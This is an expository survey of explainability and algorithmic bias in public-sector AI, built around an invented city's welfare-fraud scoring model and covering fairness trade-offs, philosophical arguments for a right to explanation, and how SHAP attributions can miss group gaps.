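# Explainability and Bias in AI Systems Used in Public Life: Detection, Correction and Limits

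## What it means to explain a model and to call it biased

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. Algorithmic fairness, which computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers all work on, studies when such systems treat people or groups unfairly. Both fields are relevant wherever governments, courts, employers and online platforms use AI systems to flag suspected fraud, rank applicants, remove speech or answer political questions. Many people hope that explanations would make these systems' biases visible so that someone could fix them. Many also believe that a democracy owes its citizens explanations, whether or not these reveal any bias. Both ideas depend on the words "explanation" and "bias", which researchers use in several senses.

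This section uses an invented city as an example. Its welfare office receives 2,000 claims a year and cannot check them all by hand, so it has bought a model that estimates, from 0 to 1, the chance that a claim contains a serious error or fraud. The developer trained the model on the results of past investigations. Its inputs include household size, hours worked, postcode, missing documents and a short letter from the claimant. Officials investigate the claims with the highest scores, and an investigation can involve home visits, demands for bank statements and a suspended payment. Three people have reason to ask where a score came from: a claimant who has just learned that she is under investigation, the official who handles her file, and the developer who maintains the model.

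### Five kinds of explanation

In the broadest sense, an explanation is any account of why a model gave an output. It may come from a separate method, a researcher who examines the model's internals, or text the model writes.

The office could avoid much of the problem by using an **interpretable model**, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. For example, it could use a points table that gives three points for a missing payslip and two for a change of income in the last quarter, with an investigation at five points or more. The claimant could add up her own points and notice a wrong entry, the official could check each point against the file, and the developer could see and change every weight. But simplicity is a matter of degree. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) counts regression formulas, which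 add up weighted features, among the models that experts can inspect. A regression with thousands of variables, however, is too large for anyone to follow. The paper also warns that a simple model may reach acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority and neglecting small groups.

**Feature attribution** gives each input feature or word a number for how much it raised or lowered one output. If the claimant's score is 0.62, SHAP or LIME (two common methods) might attribute 0.20 of it to the missing payslip and 0.12 to her postcode. She would learn what counted most against her, the official would learn what to look into, and the developer might notice a feature that should not be in the model. None of them would learn how her score would change if she moved house. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, stresses that most attributions measure associations relative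 to a chosen set of reference cases. They can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

A **counterfactual test** changes one thing in the input, such as a name, and runs the model again to see whether the output changes. The claimant could find out whether a payslip would have prevented the investigation, and the official could check whether the flag depends on something irrelevant. The developer can repeat the test on thousands of claims to see whether foreign-sounding names raise scores in general.

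If the model is a neural network, researchers can also **examine its internals**. As the network processes a claim, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A concept such as gender or party may vary along a single direction in the space of those numbers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes this approach, mechanistic interpretability, from models that are simple by design and from explanations computed afterwards. Researchers can test their interpretations by switching off parts of the network. A developer could look for where the network encodes ethnic origin and try to remove that information. The official would need an expert to explain the result, and the claimant could do little with it on her own.

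Finally, if the office uses a language model, it can ask for the **model's own stated reasons**. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. The claimant could read the stated reasons, the official could compare them with the file, and the developer could search them for mentions of ethnicity. But they may be plausible without being the actual reasons for the decision. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several earlier studies that found chains of thought did not faithfully reflect the process behind the decision, and Rystrøm and colleagues add that persuasive, humanlike wording can still make such reasons look authoritative. An unverbalized bias is a factor that changes a model's decisions but rarely appears as a reason in its chain of thought.

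A faithful explanation shows what drove a model's output. An interpretable model provides one directly because its calculation is the explanation. Explanations computed afterwards often rely on a simpler model that approximates the real one, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that they are not guaranteed to be faithful or even stable. They may also mean little to a lay reader.

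A claimant needs more than a faithful explanation, because even a perfectly faithful list of weights would leave her guessing which rule she has supposedly broken. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) observes that welfare decision letters are where the state exercises its authority and where people can contest it. Most research on explainable AI, by contrast, aims at debugging or user trust.

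Findings about one type of AI system may not hold for another. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish five types in government: hand-coded rules, "glass-box" models that learn from data but can be inspected, black-box models, general-purpose models such as chatbots, and agents that act over many steps. In their review of 91 prominent papers on AI in public administration, 41% drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support.

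### Bias as a shift and bias as a wrong

Suppose the model flags 20% of claimants from one ethnic group and 15% from another. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines bias in the neutral, descriptive sense as systematic deviation from some norm or standard, so someone has to name the standard before calling the model biased. These figures show bias if the standard is equal flag rates, but they might show none if the standard is that flags should follow actual errors.

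In the normative sense, a model is biased if its shift wrongs the people it affects. The office can establish the shift by counting, but it needs moral or legal reasons to decide whether the shift is wrongful. A gap that arises because one group more often leaves out a required document may be harmless, but it may be wrongful if the office prints its instructions in only one language. Writers often conflate the two senses. Birhane (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, applies the term to outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate", a list that mixes moral and statistical terms. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) separates the senses by treating bias as a technical concept and fairness as a normative one.

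A protected attribute is a characteristic such as ethnicity, sex or religion on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Direct bias comes from using the attribute itself, for example if the form asks for country of birth and the model adds to the score of anyone born abroad. Indirect bias comes from using proxies, which are features that carry information about the attribute without naming it, such as postcode for ethnicity in a segregated city. Even a simple rule can be indirectly biased. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a one-line rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

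Philosophers disagree about when a correlated feature should count as a proxy in a morally loaded sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes four accounts, and whether the city's postcodes count as a proxy for ethnicity depends on which one is used. On the first, strong correlation is enough, so postcode is a proxy in any segregated city. On the second, a proxy must owe all its predictive value to the protected attribute, so postcode probably doesn't qualify, because it also tracks income. On the third, the cause of the correlation matters, and past housing discrimination would make postcode a proxy. On the fourth, postcode is a proxy only if someone chose it in order to select by ethnicity. The wide definition, which covers any feature that carries information about the attribute without naming it, is more useful for detecting bias because it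 leaves open whether using the feature is wrong.

### Fairness between groups and in single cases

Group fairness is equality between groups in some statistic, such as the rate of flags or the rate of false alarms. Equality in one statistic can prevent equality in another. Suppose two ethnic groups, A and B, each make 1,000 claims. Serious errors appear in 200 of group A's claims and 100 of group B's, perhaps because more people in group A work irregular hours that the form handles badly. The table shows three ways the office could flag claims.

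| Policy | Group | Faulty claims flagged | Sound claims flagged (false alarms) | All claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| | B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 150 (15%) |
| Extra flags in group B | A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| | B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 130 of 900 (14%) | 200 (20%) |
| Fewer flags in group A | A | 70 of 200 (35%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 150 (15%) |
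| | B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 150 (15%) |

With equal error rates, the model catches the same share of faulty claims in both groups and raises false alarms at the same rate, yet it flags group A more often. If the city council insists on equal flag rates, the office can flag 50 more claims in group B. Most of those will be sound, which raises group B's false-alarm rate from 10% to 14%. The rate can't stay at 10%, because 110 of the 200 flags would then have to fall on faulty claims and group B has only 100. The council can have both equal flag rates and equal false-alarm rates if the office flags fewer claims in group A, but the office would then miss 50 faulty claims that it would otherwise have caught there. It would catch 35% of the faulty claims in group A and 60% in group B.

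In general, when both groups have the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, the gap in flag rates equals the gap in true rates multiplied by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. In the example, that is 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.05. The gap is zero only if the true rates are equal or if the model flags sound claims as often as faulty ones, which would make it useless. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives this result for yes-or-no flags, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives the version for scores.

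A further conflict is that, under equal error rates, a flag is less reliable in group B, where 60 of 150 flags are correct (40%), than in group A, where 120 of 200 are (60%). The best-known dispute in the field was of this kind. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk far more often than white ones. Defenders of the tool answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups, a property called calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, then proved that the two sides' demands conflict. Calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for the truly risky, and equal average scores across groups for the truly safe can all hold only if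 prediction is perfect or the groups' true rates are equal. Approximate versions of the three conditions face the same limit. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software, and it holds however the scores are produced, so explaining the model cannot resolve the conflict.

An explanation might at most help people choose between the measures, and that choice depends on what happens after someone is flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extra false alarms for one group look unfair if they lead to prison but not if they lead to a helpful service. Similarly, a false alarm in the city's system is a burden if it brings a home inspection but does little harm if it brings help with the form.

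Adding more measures does not settle whether a model is biased either. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that whenever two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist and still violate another. Their definition of a criterion covers any difference in averages between the groups, including many that nobody would call unfair. The theorem therefore rules out certifying fairness by checklist alone, but people can still argue that a particular short list contains everything that matters.

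Individual unfairness is the amount by which a model's output for one case changes when only the group mentioned or implied changes. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compute it by swapping the words that identify a group for those of each other group, averaging the new outputs and measuring how far that average is from the original output. Say the claimant's letter mentions her mosque and her score is 0.62. With "church" the model gives 0.50 and with "synagogue" 0.54, so the average is 0.52 and her individual unfairness is 0.10. A model can score zero on this measure and still flag one group far more often, because the swap doesn't change other details that can differ between groups, such as postcode and working hours. Some philosophers also doubt that the swap isolates the effect of group membership. If ethnicity consists partly in where people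 live and how institutions treat them, it can't be changed while everything else stays fixed.

### Detecting bias, finding its source and correcting it

People often speak of "finding and fixing" bias as one job. It is at least three, and they call for different information.

Detecting bias may not require explaining the model, because an outcome audit only compares a system's results across groups. The city can count flags per group from its own records if it knows who belongs to which group. False-alarm rates are harder to measure, because the office learns whether a claim was sound only if someone investigated it. Fazelpour and Danks describe this as the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The office would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to fill in the table above.

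An audit that finds a gap does not show where the gap came from. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) splits any such gap into four parts that add up to the whole. One part comes from the choice of outcome measure. The city's model predicts what investigators found, and if they searched group A's files harder, they found more there. Another part comes from the choice of inputs, for instance if the form records missing payslips but not whether the employer ever issues them. A third comes from the training procedure, which has to estimate patterns from limited data. The rest is the structural disadvantage of one group relative to the other, such as the irregular hours. A feature attribution describes the finished model, so it can show that postcode raised a score but not whether this resulted from skewed investigations or a real difference in errors.

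Correcting a biased model by deleting ethnicity from its inputs leaves the proxies in place. Deleting every trace of ethnicity goes too far. Smola and Smola show that if true rates differ between groups, features that carry no group information, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot help predict that outcome. Partial removal is possible, but it reduces accuracy, and the loss grows with the difference in true rates. Sometimes a model needs the attribute to be fair. If irregular hours signal an error in group B but are ordinary in group A, a model that cannot distinguish the groups will apply group B's pattern to group A's claims.

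### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

Researchers have often been more confident than their evidence justifies about how much explanations contribute to fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 papers that connect the two subjects, recording what each paper claims and on what grounds. A search for papers from 2016 onwards returned 1,003 records, which were narrowed to 122, and following citations brought the total to 175. The claims fell into seven types. Many were vague, gave no moral reason for the kind of fairness they pursued, or promised things that the methods cannot do.

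The vaguest type of claim is that explainability brings fairness in general. Some papers call explainability a precondition for fairness, and others treat it as a guarantee. Deck and colleagues reject both. Outcome statistics can show, without any explanation of the model, that it meets a fairness measure, and people can understand a model completely and still judge it unfair. Anyone who claims that explainability will make the city's model fairer should therefore have to say which fairness measure would improve, and for whom.

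Three more types follow the tasks of detecting, tracing and correcting:

- *Explanations let people report on a model's fairness.* The usual method is to check whether the protected attribute received a high attribution. A low one neither ensures equal flag rates nor is necessary for them, because proxies can do the same work and true rates can differ. Developers can also manipulate explanations so that a biased model looks harmless. How often, then, does an explanation point to ethnicity when the decision really is biased, and how often does it miss?
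- *Explanations let people find the sources of unfairness.* Critics reply that a tool such as LIME cannot detect biased data or faults in how developers selected or processed the model. Can any method tell the city whether its investigators or its claimants produced the pattern?
- *Explanations let people reduce unfairness.* Several papers use attributions to pick out features and then drop them or penalise the model for using them. Do the gaps between groups shrink afterwards, and does another measure get worse?

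The remaining three types of claim are about people. The first is that explanations inform human judgments of fairness, so that an auditor or a claimant could recognise an unfair decision. But the survey cites an experimental study in which providers had an incentive to choose whichever explanation was least likely to reveal unfairness. The test is whether people who see explanations spot biased decisions more reliably than people who do not. The second is that explanations make a system *seem* fairer. This has some support, but perceived fairness depends heavily on whether people like the outcome, and explanations have raised trust even where the scenario presented the model as unfair. Deck and colleagues argue that people should instead find a system fair only when it is, so it matters whether a claimant's opinion of the model changes with how it actually behaves. The third is that explanations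 help people act on their own idea of fairness, as when an official overrules a flag. The evidence has to show that officials overrule the right flags, since earlier experiments found that explanations often lead people to trust AI advice too much or too little.

Of the 175 papers behind the seven types, 84 evaluated methods on data, 76 were conceptual and only 29 studied human subjects, with some papers in more than one class. The survey's appendix lists about forty papers that support the claim that explanations help people reduce unfairness and two that are critical of it, while on human judgment nearly as many papers are critical as supportive. The database search dates from September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the survey is of little use for understanding models that write out their own reasons.

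A newer survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), objects that earlier surveys treat explanation as a tool for diagnosing bias and overlook that explanations can themselves be unfair. The city would therefore also need to measure whether claimants in group A receive explanations as faithful, and as useful for an appeal, as those given to group B.

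## Why a democracy might owe people explanations

Suppose an outcome audit of the city's welfare model finds no unfair difference between ethnic groups. The claimant may still think someone should tell her why she is under investigation, and several political philosophers would agree. They argue from what people in a democracy owe one another when some hold power over the rest, but they differ on whether the city must answer to the claimant or to the public, and on what it must explain.

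### Reasons that everyone could accept

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) calls one party accountable to another if it must justify its conduct to the other and may face a sanction when the justification is inadequate. His example is a bank that denies a customer a loan because of an automated credit score. The bank might defend the score by the past success of its machine learning methods, by the science behind its psychometric test or, more fancifully, by divine providence. The customer might believe in none of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards decide the matter, but if the customer's standards do, anyone with unusual standards can block even the most accurate and responsible system.

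Binns finds a way out in public reason, an idea that John Rawls and other philosophers developed to explain how common rules can bind people who disagree deeply. Such rules need a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Even if the Pope had a pipeline to God's will, to use an example that Binns takes from David Estlund, the state could not coerce atheists on the strength of Catholic doctrine. Applied to algorithms, the argument runs:

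1. Anyone who uses an algorithm to make decisions about people relies on contestable assumptions. Some concern knowledge (is a correlation enough to act on?) and some concern morality (is it fair to judge one person by how others behaved?).
2. Reasonable people disagree about these assumptions.
3. Power over people who disagree is legitimate only if its holder can justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept.
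4. Therefore, those who use algorithms to make decisions must be able to account for their systems by such principles.

The city would have to justify itself to the claimant by standards that everyone could share. It would explain the system more than her score, including where the data came from, how often the model errs, why the threshold for an investigation is set where it is, and what the office did to prevent discrimination. Sometimes the system's goal matters more than its mechanism. Binns suggests, for example, that people may care more about whether a search engine favours popular or authentic results than about how it ranks them.

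The same standard limits what people can complain about. If landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a new scoring system removes that advantage, those tenants can't object that housing is now harder to get, because religion was never a reason that everyone could accept.

Binns argues that operators should have to account for their systems even if democratic legislatures have already written public reason into laws against discrimination, because legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop and a breach may go unnoticed until the operator has to give an account.

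A harder problem is that he leaves citizens to work out the shared principles. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute over error rates and calibration appealed to equality. Public reason can exclude an official's dislike of a religion, but it may allow both of these positions. The city council would then have to defend its choice of fairness measure in public but could not show that the other choice was unreasonable.

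### Explanations people can use

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and helped the city decide whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the dismissals, and one of them, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares such cases to Kafka's *The Trial*, whose protagonist dies without learning the charge against him. In her view, both he and the teachers lacked the means of "informed self-advocacy", her term for the ability to have a say in an institution's rules, plan one's conduct around them and contest mistakes afterwards.

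She adopts T. M. Scanlon's view that rights are limits on other people's discretion, which are justified if they protect an important interest, if nothing else protects it as well and if the cost is tolerable. This gives her argument its form:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they cannot avoid an institution in which others have authority over them.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
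3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore, people subject to such institutions have a right to explanation.

The right to an explanation belongs to the individual, and it also applies to private firms that distribute goods people can hardly do without. She can mainly demand an account of the rules. To plan ahead, she needs a causal explanation of what people in her position can do to meet them. To contest a decision or comment on a proposed rule, she needs a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. She does not need the full causal history of her own score for either purpose.

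One objection to premise 3 is that evidence of wrongdoing is enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. None explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who hears that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. Still, Behm's father filed the complaint without an explanation, so the case may show the value of expert help as much as that of explanations.

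She adds expert help to the right in reply to a dilemma about premise 4. Simple explanations may leave out what matters, while detailed ones are useful only to experts, and tailoring an explanation to each person would be expensive. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, with free experts and advocates to help people use it. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system sent people debt notices based on the assumption that they had earned their income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could correct false notices without knowing any more about how the system had handled their own case.

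Robodebt, however, used simple arithmetic. To explain neural networks, Vredenburgh relies on simpler models that imitate their outputs, and she concedes that some of these models will be inaccurate. Whether an opaque procedure is then acceptable depends on the stakes. The right to explanation rules it out if an institution uses it to impose serious harms or distribute things people are entitled to, and those people have no chance to understand how to comply. If the institution is distributing benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that all applicants are equally well placed to use it.

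An explanation also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, object to the ideal of transparency because seeing how a system works does not give people power over it. Vredenburgh agrees that a person who learns why she lost a benefit cannot get the decision overturned without an appeals process, but adds that such a process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal. In her view, the city owes the claimant both an explanation and an appeals process.

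Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can serve important purposes. Vredenburgh's right is already narrower, since it does not apply when the stakes are low. She also thinks people sometimes need advice on how to win a scarce good only because there are too few ways to get it. In those cases, she thinks creating more ways would improve fairness more than explaining the rules would.

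### Power that the public can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) starts with the public instead of the claimant. He defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Software concentrates this power. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Previously, no individual could have done this outside the proper legislative and judicial processes.

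Lazar asks what power is used for, how it is used and who has the right to use it. Good results answer only the "what" question. His argument concerns the other two:

1. High-stakes power to govern people is in tension with their freedom, their equality and their collective self-government. To resolve the tension, those who hold it must follow proper procedures and have the authorisation of the governed.
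2. They meet these conditions only if the governed can find out whether they do.
3. When officials or companies govern by means of computer systems, the governed can find this out only if those in charge can explain how decisions come about.
4. Therefore, those in charge must be able to explain their decisions to the political community.

Lazar supports premise 2 with a story about a town that deputises 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, nobody can check whether he has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town failed to grant it. He similarly claims that people who cannot tell whether others treat them as equals do not have equal relations with them, because such relations consist partly in how people understand them. This claim may be too strong. Someone whom a secretive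 office treats fairly does lose something, but perhaps only the assurance of equality. That loss would still count in favour of explanations, though other goods could outweigh it more easily than they could a loss of equality itself.

The duty to explain rests on the public's authority, so it holds even if the claimant has no complaint. Even if the investigation was entirely warranted, other citizens could object that nobody had authorised the method. Lazar requires those in charge to be able to give an explanation on demand, though not with every decision. The explanation should usually be of the whole decision system, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. It should cover the rules, the training data, whether like cases receive like treatment, whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result, and which people made the design choices and on whose authority.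 Online copyright enforcement shows why authority matters. Governments have left much of it to platforms, which remove too much to avoid liability. In Lazar's view, the platforms are rewriting copyright law without authorisation, and explanations are needed to reveal this.

He says that none of this requires a technical account of a model's inner workings. But he also wants evidence that a system responds to features that matter and remains stable when the data change slightly. For a neural network, that evidence has to come from counterfactual tests, feature attributions or similar methods, so his argument depends more on technical work than he suggests.

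Many people think accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, since a patient would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine is a special case, because researchers can run trials and patients have reason to trust doctors, who share their interests. But when a judge detains a defendant on a predicted risk of rearrest, nobody can observe what that defendant would have done if released. The city's model falls between these cases, because the office could test the model's accuracy by investigating claims at random, but the office's interests differ from the claimant's.

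Disclosure can also help people game a system. If the city announces that a missing payslip counts against a claim, dishonest claimants may forge payslips. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain what causes the outcome they care about, not just the proxies they measure. A university that knows only that a ranking counts recreational facilities might build a gym that leaves its students no better off, but knowing what improves student welfare would encourage changes that help them. Such explanations work less well for fraud detection, because a dishonest claimant only wants to look honest. Lazar proposes that officials explain sensitive systems to elected representatives in confidence, as armed forces do with military secrets. That would protect the fraud model, but ordinary citizens would have to trust their representatives' judgment that it is legitimate, which is a weaker form of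 the publicity he demands.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explaining a decision means saying how and why it came about, while justifying it means giving reasons that make it right. The city could fully explain its points table and still be unable to defend it, for example if the table adds three points for missing payslips and a major local employer never issues them. Binns also distinguishes giving reasons for a system's output from adequately justifying it. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish models that people cannot follow from models whose rules they can follow but whose logic makes no intuitive sense to them. A simpler model solves only the first problem. For the second, people need to know why the developers built the model as they did, and a description of the finished model does not include that.

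Some philosophers conclude that justification is what matters. *Justifiability and AI* proposes it as a goal for AI systems, in answer to the criticism that explanations computed afterwards merely rationalise a system's decisions. The proposal draws on the distinction between the reasons someone acted on (motivating reasons) and the reasons that count in favour of the act (normative reasons). Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that it would be a mistake to pursue transparent AI so that people can challenge decisions, because people need justifiable AI instead. If the office suspends the claimant's payment, she can object that her claim was sound, and the model's calculations may have no bearing on whether it was.

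Lazar replies that justifying the result shows only that power served a good end, and a dictator who rules wisely and benignly is still a dictator. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision has no justification. Both sides seem right, but about different complaints. Evidence about her own file is enough if the claimant disputes the result, but if she suspects that her mosque counted against her in the model, she needs to know how it produced her score.

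### Whether human officials are any easier to understand

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure draws a stricter conclusion from public reason than Binns does. His argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Organisations must be able to justify decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities by reasons that citizens can share.
2. An organisation cannot do this if it is unable to explain what its algorithm decided.
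3. Therefore, the law should oblige any organisation that automates such decisions to demonstrate that it can explain and justify them.

This duty concerns particular decisions and the people they affect. It also applies to the choice to automate, because an organisation that cannot meet the duty should not hand the decision to a model.

John Zerilli and colleagues suspect a double standard in how people expect humans and machines to explain their decisions. Human decision-makers often do not know what moved them, and psychological studies suggest that they make up plausible reasons afterwards. The public generally accepts those reasons without asking what happened in the official's brain. On this view, it would be unfair to demand a complete causal account from a machine, and reasons like those officials give should be enough.

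Maclure replies that the comparison sets a single mind against a single neural network and ignores the institutions in which officials reason. An official keeps a file, answers to colleagues and may have to defend her decision on appeal, so others can test her reasons without knowing what went on in her head. Lazar agrees that an institution can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had authority, without access to private motives. He thinks institutions could meet the same demands when they use algorithms.

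Others look for differences between people and machines. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out that giving a reason often changes how a person behaves afterwards. An official who says she opened an investigation because a payslip was missing is under some pressure to treat the next missing payslip the same way. A program that generates explanations for a separate model puts no such pressure on the model. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that people understand human decisions partly through the social norms behind them, even if the decision-maker cannot state her reasons. This makes human decisions easier to interpret than those of AI systems, though not necessarily fairer.

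The appeal to institutions can also support the other side. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that AI calls for no duty of explanation beyond what the law already requires, because brains and language models are both inaccessible, and it emphasises robust institutions as the safeguard. On this view, an opaque model might be acceptable if the procedures around it were good enough. In the city, the model only selects files, and an official could write proper reasons for every suspended payment. But those reasons would not explain why the office opened the claimant's file and not her neighbour's, a choice the model made.

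*Explainability, public reason, and medical artificial intelligence* responds to Maclure by defending the use of medical AI that nobody can explain, at least when the risk is lower, as long as it passes rigorous performance tests and administrative bodies evaluate it. Hospitals could then tell the public why they adopted a model and how well it performed, but not why it gave a particular patient a particular result. Binns also leaves it to public reason whether such an explanation is enough. Citizens may decide that an organisation's justification fails by default if it can say only that a neural network produced the decision.

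### How these duties differ from finding bias

The four arguments would require different things of the welfare office:

| Argument | To whom the office must answer | What it must explain | What it might have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns | The person affected, by standards that all could accept | The system's goals, assumptions and design | A public defence of its threshold and fairness measure |
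| Vredenburgh | The person affected, with expert help | The rules and the reasons for them | A plain account of what leads to an investigation, a free adviser and a way to appeal |
| Lazar | The political community, sometimes through its representatives | The decision system and who authorised it | Records of rules, data, tests and design choices |
| Maclure | The people whose rights, wellbeing or opportunities are at stake | Particular decisions | Proof that it can explain and justify them, as a condition of automating |

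The office could owe all of this even if explanations did nothing to uncover bias. A claimant who was flagged because of a clerical error needs to know about the error, whatever her ethnicity. Vredenburgh herself doubts that people can usually recognise unfairness in a single case. She describes how, under US discrimination law, the first sign of bias comes from statistical patterns in whom an employer hires, and the employer must then justify the practice.

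The two claims still overlap. Lazar says the public must be able to check, among other things, whether like cases are treated equally. He recommends counterfactual tests for this, but admits that proxies for race limit what the tests can show. If such methods regularly missed bias, the city would still have a duty to the public but could not fully meet it.

### Premises that need evidence

Philosophers can establish by argument that good results alone do not make power legitimate, and can work out what an explanation is for and who should receive it, but argument alone cannot show that any existing method produces such explanations. Vredenburgh's claim that explanations of algorithms are "both possible and cheap" is a claim about technology. It holds for a points table, but for a neural network it depends on whether a simplified account is faithful to the network. She argues herself that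 a false explanation is useless or harmful to the person who relies on it.

Her premise that explanations protect people's interests also depends on how claimants and their advisers use them. If most claimants couldn't make sense of an explanation, her argument would support spending the money on advisers and appeals instead. Lazar's argument would be less affected, because he could still require the city to answer to representatives with the time and expertise to question it. But his claim that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely in the long run is empirical too. The replies to the double-standard objection also assume that officials tend to keep to the reasons they give, and that files, colleagues and appeals expose them when they don't.

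## What feature attributions can and cannot show about bias

When researchers use feature attributions to check a model for bias, whether a low score for the protected attribute should reassure them depends on how the method calculates it. SHAP, one such method, uses a calculation from game theory.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

Suppose Ann can earn 10 euros alone, Ben can earn 20 alone, and together they can earn 50. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the 50: let the players join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. If Ann comes first, she adds 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben comes first, he adds 20 and Ann adds 30. Ann's share is therefore 20 and Ben's is 30. With N players, the share of player i is

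φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all N! orders, S is the set of players who arrived before i, and v gives what a set of players can earn. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three conditions that together single out this division of the total. Players who always add the same amount get the same share, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares in two separate games add up to the share in the combined game.

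In SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's expected score given only the features in S. The attributions add up to the difference between one claimant's score and the average score.

### A gap that does not run through ethnicity

Suppose the welfare office replaces its model with a formula that anyone can read. A claim gets 0.5 points for each recent change of address and 0.3 points for each month of irregular income. The file also records ethnicity, but the formula gives it zero weight. Groups A and B are the same size. The average claimant has 1.5 recent address changes and 3 months of irregular income, which gives a score of 1.65 points.

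For a formula like this, the usual version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the distance between the claimant's value and the average. A claimant with three address changes and five months of irregular income scores 3.0, which is 1.35 above average. Her moves account for 0.5 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.75 of that and her income for 0.3 × (5 − 3) = 0.60. Her ethnicity accounts for nothing. The groups, however, differ:

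| Feature | Average in group A | Average in group B | Points in group A | Points in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Months of irregular income | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ethnicity (weight zero) | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the office changed the recorded ethnicity on every file, no score would move. Yet group A's average score is twice group B's.

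Attributions can show which features produce this gap if the office averages them by group. In group A, address changes contribute 0.25 on average and irregular income 0.30, while in group B they contribute −0.25 and −0.30. The differences, 0.5 and 0.6, add up to the whole gap. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of the SHAP software's documentation, recommends this procedure and tests it on simulated loan applications in which men and women are equally likely to default. When the simulation understated women's incomes by up to $30,000, women's predicted risk rose, and the averaged attributions correctly traced the increase to reported income.

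The attributions would have pointed to the same feature if women had really earned less, as SHAP acknowledges. The 0.5 points attributed to address changes are just as ambiguous. People who move often may make more mistakes on their forms, landlords may give group A only short leases, or the city's register may count some of group A's moves twice. The attribution is 0.5 in every case, although the first might be a legitimate ground for an investigation and the last is plainly not.

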